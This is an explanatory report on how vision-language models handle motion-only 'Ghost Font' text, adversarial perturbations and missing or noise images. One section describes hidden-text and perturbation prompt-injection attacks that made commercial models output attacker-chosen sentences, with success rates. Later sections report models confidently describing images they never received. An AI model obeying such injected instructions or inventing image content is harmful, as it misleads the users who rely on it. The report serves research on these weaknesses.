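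The researchers ran ten models as agents that watched the video in a web browser. They also gave the same models the frames directly, at ten frames per second. As a control, they kept only the dots inside the letters, so that every frame showed the letter shapes. The table gives results for four of the ten models. Guessing would score 16.7%.

| Model | In a browser | Frames supplied directly | Frames without the background |
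|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0% | 16.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.5% | 18.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.5% | 21.5% | 100% |

With 200 questions, scores from guessing vary by about 2.6 points either way, so even the 21.5% is roughly what the luckiest of ten guessers might get. In the browser, seven of the ten models scored exactly 13.5%, or 27 out of 200. Seven independent guessers would almost never get the same score, so these models probably saw nothing and kept choosing the same option, such as the first in the list.

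The browser scores are weak evidence about motion perception because the agents worked from screenshots. Each screenshot is a single frame, and if the frame is well made, nobody can do better than guess from it. The middle column is better evidence, though the comparison with people isn't quite fair. People watched at 30 frames per second, and the participants in SpookyBench couldn't read most of the words at 10. Still, the models got nothing measurable from 30 frames, when two could be enough.

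Models also perceive motion poorly outside noise videos. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to choose which of six ways a camera was moving. People were right 98% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 24.3% of the time. Models can still score well on ordinary video tests. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) argues that a single frame, together with a sense of which answers are likely, often accounts for much of the score on tests that supposedly require understanding time, a shortcut that noise videos remove.

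The models in these tests date from early 2026 or earlier, and none could run code on the video in the MVCAP-Bench tests. Ghost Font became famous partly because users gave newer models that ability.

### How Ghost Font is built

Eric Lu, the designer behind Mixfont, published Ghost Font in July 2026. A visitor types up to 36 characters, and the web page turns them into a downloadable video. According to Popular Science, the dots in the letters move up the screen and the others move down. The default speed is 120 pixels per second, which would be 4 pixels per frame at 30 frames per second. Mixfont concedes that Ghost Font isn't a font in the usual sense, since there is no font file.

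The decoy, "written in Ghost Font", stays still in every video, and its stillness matters more than its wording. Averaging many frames blurs the moving dots into an even grey, so the real message fades and the decoy becomes clearer. A long-exposure photograph of the screen has the same effect. Blurring a frame or stepping back from the screen also helps to reveal the decoy. These are natural things to try on a noisy picture, but they bring out the decoy instead of the real message.

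The decoy can mislead people too. Several users saw only the decoy on a phone, and some could switch between the two messages by zooming or turning the phone sideways, presumably because smaller dots blend together. Other users read the moving message instantly and had trouble finding the decoy.

It is not yet clear whether a single Ghost Font frame meets the zero-information condition. The decoy doesn't rule this out, because it is the same in every video. Mixfont says that the dots in the letters look exactly like the background and that no single image reveals anything about the message, but dots that look identical can still differ statistically, as the 3-pixel squares showed. One user posted an enlarged frame in which some dots ended abruptly, as if cut off, and others replied that the cuts were probably part of the decoy. Settling the question would require the generator's code, which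 Lu planned to release, or many frames made with different messages.

The web page has a much bigger leak because the typed message is in an ordinary text field, so an agent that reads the page's source can copy it without looking at the dots. A downloaded video doesn't have this weakness.

### What models found in the videos

Lu gave Ghost Font videos to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and to Claude Fable at its maximum reasoning setting. Both models could write and run code, but both reported the decoy and missed the real message. Mixfont says such models struggled until the prompt named the exact technique. Given a screenshot, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a message instead. In Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI*, a journalist got only the decoy from ChatGPT and Gemini. Tom's Guide's *Someone created a 'Ghost Font' that humans can read but AI can't* mentions developers who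 succeeded after explaining the illusion or letting the model analyse the frames.

Users who tried it that month reported many successes, but a large share of them had found the decoy without realising it. This mistake was easy to make because Mixfont's default message was "GHOST FONT", which is also how the decoy ends. Only the reports in which the user typed something else are worth weighing.

One user recorded a video of their own text and asked GPT-5.6 only what the text was. The user reports that the model returned the typed text, and posted a list of its steps. According to that list, the model extracted frames, tried blurring and shrinking them, and checked whether the picture was a stereogram, a pattern that hides a three-dimensional shape. It then measured how far the pixels had shifted between frames, computed the optical flow and built a map of vertical movement, in which the words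 appeared. Another user first got the decoy from ChatGPT. After the user switched to a different message and told the model that movement formed the text, it read the real message.

A third user gave GPT-5.6 Sol a one-second clip with the default text. After about three minutes the model worked out that motion defined the letters, and after four it had an image of them. It answered "GHOST FONT" after 13 minutes and 36 seconds. This is weaker evidence because the answer overlaps with the decoy, but the intermediate image and the absence of "written in" from the answer both suggest that the model read the real message.

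The best evidence on whether Claude Fable can recover text that exists only in motion comes from its use of a program. One user told it to find the hidden message with OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, and reported that it succeeded on the first attempt. Another user gave the same model a vaguer prompt and got only the decoy.

Lu's failures and the users' successes are compatible. The prompts, clip lengths and reasoning settings differed, and a model that stops at the decoy in one run may keep going in the next. The reports show that these models can sometimes recover a message from a Ghost Font video. Nobody has published a success rate over many videos with random text, so how often they succeed without a hint is unknown.

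### Recovering the message step by step

The program that the user posted is worth following, because each step corresponds to part of the argument about two frames.

1. It estimates how far the background moved between one frame and the next, by a method called phase correlation. If the second frame is a copy of the first moved by a distance d, then their Fourier transforms, which describe each frame as a sum of waves, differ only by a factor of e^(−2πik·d) for each wave k. The program isolates this factor and transforms it back, which gives a single spike at d. A Ghost Font video should produce two spikes, one for each sheet, and the background's is taller because it covers more of the frame.

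2. It moves the second frame back by that distance, so that the background dots of the two frames lie on top of each other. If the letters moved 4 pixels up while the background moved 4 pixels down, the letter dots are now 8 pixels out of place.

3. It subtracts one frame from the other and ignores the sign. Where the background dots coincide, the result is close to zero. Inside the letters, unrelated dots lie on top of each other, and with equal numbers of black and white dots about half of the pixels differ.

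4. It blurs the result slightly and repeats the process for five pairs of neighbouring frames, then averages. The blur merges scattered differences into solid strokes, and the averaging reduces errors from compression. According to the program's notes, the text itself drifts slowly, so a longer window would smear the letters.

5. It chooses a brightness threshold that best separates the pixels into two groups, a technique called Otsu's method, and turns one group black and the other white. If text-recognition software is available, the program then runs it on the finished picture.

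In principle, the first three steps need only two frames, and another user confirmed this. With about 20 lines of code, that user tried different vertical shifts, found the one that best aligned frame 1 with frame 7, and subtracted one frame from the other, which revealed the real message. A user who combined two screenshots with ordinary filters got the decoy.

Subtracting frames without aligning them first, as several people suggested, should fail because the dots would change both inside and outside the stroke, as they did in the row of 16 cells.

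A success like this counts as tool-assisted decoding, the fourth sense of "perceives". GPT-5.6 reportedly worked out the method without a hint, which takes real problem-solving but isn't direct reading. The success is therefore consistent with the near-chance scores of models that had only the frames. If the encoder contributes to the answer, it does so only after the program has turned the motion into large black letters on a white page.

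## Do models respond to image changes that people cannot see?

Models do respond to image changes that people cannot see. Since 2013, researchers have used such changes to cause errors in image classifiers, which pick a label from a fixed list. In 2026, small changes to photographs made several commercial vision-language models output a sentence chosen by an attacker. These responses don't show that a model read hidden words, because most such changes contain none.

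### Faint text and adversarial perturbations

Faint text, such as near-white letters on a white page, is still text, and anyone who raises the contrast can read it.

Raising the contrast of a typical adversarial perturbation shows only coloured noise. This noise can change a model's label from "cat" to "dog" without the picture containing the word "dog", so there is usually no message to decode.

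Resizing can also produce text that a person didn't see in the original image. Suppose a program shrinks a picture from 1,024 pixels wide to 256, replacing each block of 16 pixels with one. A crude program copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 15. If someone draws letters using only the copied pixels, the letters appear at full strength in the small picture. In the original, those pixels fill only a sixteenth of each letter's area and look like faint speckle. If they are 160 brightness steps darker than their neighbours, a program that averages each block instead leaves a difference of only 10 steps.

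This technique deliberately exploits aliasing. A model that reports such text has read it correctly, but from a resized copy that differs from the image the user saw. Whether the technique works on a given service depends on how the service resizes images, and viewing the resized copy would show what the model received.

### How tiny changes add up

Treat an image x as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and a perturbation δ as a list of changes to them. Researchers usually limit the size of each change:

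|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

With ε = 8/255, no pixel value changes by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Some papers write the same limit as ε = 8.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a deep network choose a particular wrong label. They altered varied photographs so slightly that the differences were hard to see, and AlexNet, a leading classifier at the time, labelled them all "ostrich". On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made a small network misclassify every image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

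The direction of the changes therefore matters far more than their size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick way to find a harmful direction:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss, which measures how wrong a model with weights θ is about image x when the correct label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising each value in the image would increase or reduce the loss. The formula keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

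The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. The perturbation shifts the score by the sum of wᵢδᵢ. That sum is largest when every δᵢ has the same sign as its weight, and it then equals ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If ε is 8/255 and m is 0.01, the shift is

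(8/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 47.

Each value contributes only about 0.0003. In a standard classifier, a gap of 10 between two classes' scores already corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1, so a shift of 47 would overturn almost any correct answer.

Random noise is much weaker because most of its effects cancel out. If all the weights have size 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the typical shift is about 0.12. The calculated perturbation has 388 times the effect. This ratio is the square root of the number of values in the picture (150,528), so it grows with the picture's size.

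Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography" because the model responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the picture are far stronger. Steganography normally means hiding a message, but these image changes contain no written message.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply, and their one-step formula does work on deep networks. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes along the path from an image to its adversarial version, and found that the path crosses many linear pieces. Paths in the gradient-sign direction tended to cross more of them than paths in random directions. The sum above still shows how changes too small to see can add up to a large one, but it can't be the full explanation for deep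 networks.

### Features or bugs?

Perhaps a perturbation works because it contains something real. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

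E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst perturbation within the limit:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

The shape of a cat's ears might pass both tests, while a faint pattern in the texture of its fur might pass only the first. On this account, perturbations alter features that pass only the first test.

Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, until a classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the collection looked mislabelled, with dogs called ships and frogs called trucks. They trained a new classifier on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

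In a harder version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled ships. A classifier that learned what people see in those pictures would get nearly every test photograph wrong, but accuracy was 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new classes.

That evidence is strong, but it doesn't cover every perturbation. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not separately trained copies of it. Ilyas and colleagues accept this counterexample in a footnote and claim only that fragile features are one cause of networks' vulnerability to perturbations.

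Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Training on ordinary perturbations gave 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. Training on Nakkiran's type gave 11.3% and 7.8%, close to chance. They call Nakkiran's type "adversarial bugs", meaning quirks of one trained network.

They also estimated how common the bugs are by testing each successful perturbation on four retrained copies of the network. At ε = 3/255, about 40% of the perturbations hardly changed the copies' outputs, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. Very small perturbations thus often exploit quirks of a single network, while larger ones mostly exploit features that different networks share. The bugs are also fragile. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, 86% of the pictures with bugs went back to their original label, whereas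 95% of ordinary adversarial pictures kept the false one.

Other critics accept that the features exist but question what they are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) holds these patterns to a higher standard. If they were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns are tied to things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which are small but highly predictive parts of an animal.

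Changes that look like noise may contain shapes people can recognize. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that several networks produced for the same picture, and the result showed the shape of a frog. Each perturbation probably mixes a faint picture with noise specific to its network, and averaging removes the noise. However, finding a faint shape doesn't show that a perturbation can contain a sentence.

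### Instructions hidden in pictures

An attacker can try to make a vision-language model produce a particular sentence by placing an instruction in a picture for the model to follow instead of the user's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The simplest version uses ordinary text that blends into the background.

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) added written instructions to everyday photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo, an older model. An attempt succeeded if the model gave the attacker's output instead of describing the photograph. When the text was bright purple and in the middle of the picture, twelve wordings succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. The success rate fell as the text became harder to see.

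| How the text blends in | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| One colour for all the text, close to the average of its background | 64% |
| A separate colour for each letter, matched to the patch behind it | 25% |
| Each pixel of the text only slightly brighter than the photograph | 10% |

The 64% success rate was the best among the blended versions, and it required text that differed from the background average by 20 brightness steps. With no added brightness, the same text succeeded 18% of the time. Nagaraja and colleagues describe the text as nearly invisible but report no test with human viewers. Success might also be lower in normal use, because they sent each photograph without a user's question that could compete with the hidden instruction.

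Rewording the instruction raised success from 41% to 64%, although its colour and position stayed the same. This is good evidence that the model was reading the text, because the improvement would be hard to explain if the text had only disturbed the model's output.

In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) combined faint text with an adversarial perturbation and limited the total change to 16 brightness steps per value. Because they had no access to the commercial models' internals, they calculated the changes on three public image encoders and relied on the effect carrying over.

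The attack was meant to make the model output a recommendation such as "Search ICML website" when asked to describe a photograph, and a false "None of the above" when asked a question about a picture. Each test used 100 pictures. Another language model scored how closely the answer matched the target output in meaning, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success.

| Model | Descriptions: success | Descriptions: average score | Questions: success | Questions: average score |
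|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.339 | 82% | 0.820 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 0.249 | 58% | 0.576 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 0.348 | 79% | 0.787 |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 0.029 | 2% | 0.020 |

The success rates for descriptions overstate how well the attacks worked. Even if every failure scored zero, GPT-4o's successes would average only about 0.46. Ding and colleagues say this test requires the exact target sentence, but many of the successes must have resembled it only loosely. The question results are much clearer, since the successes there must have scored close to 1. Some weaker attacks under the same limit almost never produced "None of the above", so the models weren't giving that answer by default.

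On a larger set of 1,000 photographs, the success rate for descriptions was 64.7% for GPT-4o, 54.4% for GPT-5 and 73.2% for Gemini 2.5. It is unclear why Claude 4.5 resisted. Its encoder may differ more from the three public encoders, or it may be better at ignoring instructions in pictures. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates could be quite different for newer models.

The changes may also not be truly "covert". Ding and colleagues call them subtle based on example pictures, and report no test of whether people notice them. Sixteen steps is a fairly large limit, so a person could well see some texture in a plain sky or wall.

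### Can an affected model say what affected it?

Ding and colleagues didn't set out to answer this question, but they remark that the faint text had little influence on the models unless the prompt drew attention to it, for example by asking whether the picture contained any text. So a model may be able to find faint words when asked, even if those words would not have changed its answer to another question.

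When the researchers removed the faint text and kept the perturbation, the success rate for GPT-4o's descriptions fell from 74% to 54%. The model still output something at least loosely like the target sentence for about half of the photographs, although they no longer contained its letters. The program had calculated the perturbation to make the photograph's vectors resemble those of the sentence and of a picture of it, so the information came from the image, but in a form that probably no person could read.

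This is an exception to the rule that perturbations contain no message. It also limits what the model could report about the cause. Ding and colleagues also checked whether a model's description of the altered photograph resembled its description of a plain picture of the target text, in white words on black. By the same generous threshold, it did in 81% of cases for GPT-4o and 56% for GPT-5. A model that describes white words on a black background is describing the vectors it received reasonably well, even though the description is false of the photograph.

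The model has no unaltered copy of the image, so it can't identify the perturbation as the cause by comparing its answers to the two versions. Asking it to explain its answer wouldn't help much, since the language part would build the explanation from the same altered vectors and could easily produce a plausible one whether or not it was true. Ding and colleagues report no test of such explanations, so how well a model can recognise this kind of influence remains an open question.

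### Do the same changes affect people?

Changes designed to fool models also affect people, but only slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns that cut off further visual processing. The viewers then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had calculated each perturbation using ten networks at once, with the input blurred much as the eye blurs it. They set the perturbation size to ε = 32, which is noticeable on a screen.

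Any noise might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so the control pictures had the same perturbation, flipped upside down. Flipping preserves the amount and texture of the noise but almost completely removes its effect on networks. Of the 35 people who saw cats and dogs, 29 did worse on the perturbed pictures than on the clean ones, and 22 did worse on the perturbed pictures than on the flipped controls.

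In another condition, neither answer choice was correct. For example, a viewer might see an aeroplane perturbed toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the targeted label more often than chance, which simple loss of image quality can't explain.

The overall effect was modest. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, where errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped controls. People with unlimited time generally saw the original animal, but in a later version without a time limit, 50 people mislabelled 13.5% of the perturbed cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% of the controls. At ε = 32, the perturbation may hide some of the details that tell the animals apart.

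Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller changes, with ε between 2 and 16. They showed people two versions of one picture side by side, let them look for as long as they liked, and asked, for example, which version looked more like a cat. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments.

The most convincing of these used a picture that belonged to neither of the classes being tested. For example, one version of an omelette picture was perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". People sometimes had to choose which omelette was more like a cat, and sometimes which was more like a truck. Their choices shifted with the question, favoring the version perturbed toward the class it named. If they had simply preferred the sharper or less noisy version, they would have picked the same one for both questions.

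At ε = 2, people followed the perturbation 52% of the time, while a neural network not used to make the pictures followed it 85.3% of the time. Nobody could notice a 2-point bias in their own choices, because chance typically shifts the count by 5 either way in 100 answers. The bias would reach two standard deviations only after about 2,500 answers. The researchers could detect it because they pooled answers from hundreds of people.

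### Can people guess what the machine saw?

People might be able to predict a machine's mistake even when they don't share it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had labelled some strange pictures and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network had labelled "bagel" or "pinwheel" with high confidence, and some looked like television static. Most were not photographs with invisible changes.

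When participants chose between the machine's label and a random alternative, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of participants chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

That last figure is easy to misread because a participant could count as agreeing after matching just 2 of the 48 pictures. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) calculates that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have met that standard. Its reanalysis of the data found that people matched the machine on about 10% of the pictures, compared with the 2% expected from guessing. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on as many as half the pictures.

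The remaining agreement came partly from a few pictures that do look like their labels, such as one of a chain-link fence. For others, people seem to have ruled out labels by colour or shape. For example, the network labelled a picture of a glowing orange curve "volcano". That is an easy choice among random alternatives, but Dujmović and colleagues offered the similar alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" instead. Across ten pictures, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar ones, where guessing would give 25%.

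They also made new pictures resembling static that networks classified with confidence. People matched the networks' answers no better than chance overall, and not reliably better on any single picture. The static in Zhou and Firestone's experiment had produced 29% agreement, against 12.5% for guessing, perhaps because close inspection reveals a small object near the centre of each of those pictures. So whether people agree with networks about static depends on how it was made as well as on the alternatives they choose from.

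Both sides agree that people can't decipher some perturbations. In one well-known example, a network labels an altered picture of a panda a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon, even with only two labels to choose from, and attribute this partly to the limits of eyesight and screens. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also make mistakes over changes that people easily see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

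### Influence, reading and noticing

A picture can influence someone who reads nothing in it, as the 52% result shows. Faint text can be readable but have little influence, as Ding and colleagues found when they used it alone. A viewer may also notice noise on a picture of a cat without realizing that it points toward "dog". Evidence that an image change is noticeable, readable or influential is therefore poor evidence for the other two, and each needs its own comparison.

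A test of whether a perturbation influences answers needs a control image changed by the same amount, such as one with the perturbation flipped. An unaltered image is a weaker control because any noise might shift the answers.

To test whether a model can read faint text in an image, a tester can replace one random word with another in the same faint colour and position. A model that can read the text will report the new word, which a model merely disturbed by the noise would do only by chance.

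To test whether a model notices changes, the tester mixes altered and unaltered pictures and asks the model which ones were changed. False alarms matter as much as correct detections. A model that labels 90% of the altered pictures as altered, but also 85% of the unaltered ones, can barely tell the two groups apart.

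## Why do models report messages in images that contain none?

In July 2026, Riley Goodside, who had been tricking vision models with hidden text since 2023, made a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image of random noise and asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for the hidden message in it. Each model returned a different sentence. The image had no message, so both answers were false decodings, which are messages reported from an image that does not contain them.

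The disagreement alone was reason to doubt the decodings, because two models that had read the same message should have returned the same words. Agreement would have been less informative, since models trained on similar text can make the same guess.

The Ghost Font case is less clear. Mixfont gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro a screenshot of a video and reports that after 19 minutes the model hallucinated a message. People discussing the result online said the model's answer was "Written in Morse Code". One called it fully invented, but another replied that the screenshot faintly shows the decoy, "written in Ghost Font", and that the model had probably made out the first two words and guessed the rest.

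The second person is probably right. Both phrases consist of "written in", a five-letter word (GHOST or MORSE) and a four-letter word (FONT or CODE), and 11 of their 18 letters match in the same position. A model that had seen nothing would be unlikely to produce a phrase so close to the decoy. Mixfont is correct that nobody had written the reported message, but it looks more like a bad guess from a partial reading than an invention.

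These cases show that false decoding happens, but not how often. Each answer came from a single run, and people tend to post the runs that surprise them.

### Answers about missing and blank images

The closest thing to a measured rate comes from experiments in which models answer questions about images they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions, such as which fracture an X-ray shows, in 20 categories and sent them to models with no image attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most of the models confidently described the absent image 90% to 100% of the time.

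Some of the questions involved reading text. When asked to transcribe a handwritten note, Gemini 3 Pro produced a reminder to check the milk's expiration date, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced an apology from someone who was "just not strong enough". Gemini 3 Pro also produced a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342. A specific, fluent transcription is therefore poor evidence that a model has seen any text.

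GPT-5 scored the responses and counted every one that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed doubt. That could have included evasive answers, so the rates may be a little high.

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, blanked the image instead of leaving it out, which is closer to Goodside's test. They tested nine open models on questions from existing benchmarks, for a total of 9,000 model-question pairs. The models refused to answer in 47.8% of the pairs. In 28.1%, the model made up an answer even though the researchers' measurements indicated that it had registered the blank and that the image affected its output. In 80% of these made-up answers, human annotators found no sign that the image had been blank.

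The averages hide large differences between models. The Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72%.

OpenAI ran a similar test for the GPT-5 system card, its safety report on that model. It removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and counted how often models gave deceptive answers. The rate was 87% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5's thinking version. However, in the test by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a complete radiology report on a chest X-ray it had not been given. The two tests used different questions, settings and definitions, so a low rate in one is only weak evidence of a low rate in the other.

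None of these experiments involved asking a model to find a hidden message in noise. A model that receives a noise image has real vectors and must judge whether they contain a message, which is harder than noticing that an attachment is missing. *Mirage* suggests that models may also answer without using the image when there is one, a hypothesis that *Mirage Probes* (2026) explores. That makes the comparison with noise reasonable, but the rates from these experiments shouldn't be applied to noise images. The models are also older than the two Goodside tested.

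### How a question can supply the message

A user who asks "What is the hidden message?" assumes that there is one. Asadi and colleagues tested the effect of such an assumption by giving GPT-5.1 benchmark questions without their images. In one version, they left the questions unchanged. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and that it should guess. The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told that the image was missing, so the wording affected its answers even though it had no image in either version.

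A false statement about attachments also had a strong effect. The companies' chat products noticed missing images more often than the same models did when developers called them directly. But when the prompt began with a line such as "Number of attachments: 1", the chat products invented images about as often as the directly called models did.

The required answer format can also leave a model no room to express doubt. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) asked several models which of four things was visible in an image, without supplying the image, and told them to answer with a single phrase. GPT-5 Thinking chose "a person's arm". A Qwen model answered "Red and white striped wall", although the wall on the list was purple and white. The demonstration used only two questions, too few to estimate how often models answer this way, but the stronger models didn't reliably do better.

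A leading question doesn't always make a model report a message. In HC-Bench, the 2025 test with words hidden in scenes, most models denied that a word was there even when the prompt named it. This may be because HC-Bench asked whether the picture contained hidden content, so "no" was a natural answer, whereas asking what a message says assumes that there is one. The HC-Bench pictures also showed ordinary scenes that the models could describe instead.

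*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation of why models fill the gap. Their training data contain no absent or mismatched images, so training puts no pressure on what they do in that situation. Suppose that a model then averages over the images that its training makes likely for the question:

p(a | q) = Σᵥ p(a | q, v) × p̂(v | q)

Here q is the question, a is an answer and v is a possible image. The last term is the probability that the model in effect assigns to image v after seeing only the question. When people ask what the hidden message in an image says, the image usually has one, so nearly all of this probability goes to images with messages. The model then answers as if it had been given one of those images.

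This account also predicts that invented content will be noteworthy, because people collect and ask about pictures that show something. Asadi and colleagues found this in medicine when they asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying the images. The model reported disease much more often than normal findings. The account likewise predicts that a model shown a noise image will avoid answering "there is nothing here", because that answer is dull.

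Models may also have some internal signal that something named in the question is absent from the image. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) found that models often treat absent things as visible. But certain neurons responded differently to words for absent things, and a detector that used those neurons reduced the errors. Like Hong and Quan's 28.1%, this result suggests that models give some false answers because they fail to use information they already have.

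### Completing a fragment

Language models learn to continue text, so they are good at extending two legible words into a plausible phrase. "Written in" followed by two blurred words could end in many ways, and "Morse Code" fits a picture that seems to hide a message.

Familiarity may also explain the sentence Claude returned to Goodside, which resembled an instruction he had hidden in off-white letters in 2023. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* quotes that instruction. A model asked for hidden text may well produce a widely shared example of it, but one resemblance could easily be a coincidence.

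There is much better evidence that models can generally use learned language patterns in place of visual information. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions (48%) without any images, compared with 76% with them. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions, it beat the large vision-language models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. It also wrote convincing explanations of what the X-rays showed.

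Those models could base their guesses on whole questions, often with a list of possible answers. A noise image and a short prompt give a model far fewer clues, so its guess will sound just as natural but will almost never be right.

### When guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most tests reward it. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however small p is.

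A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess earns

p − c(1 − p)

on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three points, it should be more than 75% sure.

Training on hidden-image puzzles may teach models the same habit even if the grading is otherwise sensible. If every puzzle contains a message, answering "there is no message" never earns a point. Adding images without messages would make that answer correct for some puzzles.

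Kalai and colleagues also trace errors to an earlier stage, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. Birthdays follow no pattern that would let a model work out one it hasn't learned. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model can't work out a message from pure noise either, and the answers differed there too.

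They formalize this by comparing the task of producing a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, when half of the given statements are valid and half are errors. Under their assumptions, the error rate of a model trained only on text is roughly at least twice as high when producing statements as when judging them. A model that can only guess whether a stated birthday is correct, and so is wrong half the time, should therefore get nearly all birthdays wrong when it has to produce them. The result applies to models before any further training, and such a model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know.

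OpenAI's results come closest to testing the training explanation. While training GPT-5, OpenAI gave it tasks it couldn't complete, including questions about images that had been removed, and rewarded it for admitting this. GPT-5 is the model that scored 9% where o3 had scored 87%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the reward can't account for the whole drop, but such a large drop on the kind of task that OpenAI trained for suggests that the reward helped. It evidently didn't solve the problem for noise, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, still has it.

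### What a long search finds in noise

A model with image tools can try one filter after another, and each attempt is another chance for random shapes to resemble letters.

Suppose a program divides Goodside's image into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and makes each block black or white, depending on whether its average is darker or lighter than mid-grey. This produces a grid of 32 by 32 random cells. A simple capital letter fits in a patch 5 cells wide and 7 high, and a random patch has about a 1 in 3,900 chance of matching a particular letter in at least 28 of its 35 cells. The patch can sit in 728 positions, and comparing each position with 26 letters makes 18,928 comparisons. We should therefore expect about five rough letters in one blurred picture of pure noise, and nearly a hundred in twenty such pictures.

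Those letters will be scattered and often overlap. A whole word in a straight line is much rarer, so a search is unlikely to produce a sentence by itself. It can produce a few fragments, which a model then completes using language patterns it has learned. The search can also naturally end when something looks like text, but it has no obvious stopping point if nothing does.

The 19-minute run fits this account but doesn't test it, because there was a faint decoy to find and a single run doesn't show what a shorter search would have returned. A proper test would give a model many noise images, vary the number of operations it may use, and measure whether false decodings become more common as that number rises.

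### People who saw an S in noise

People also find letters in noise when they expect them. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003), the psychologists Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns showed three observers 20,000 noise pictures each and told them that half contained the letter S. None did, but every observer reported the letter thousands of times.

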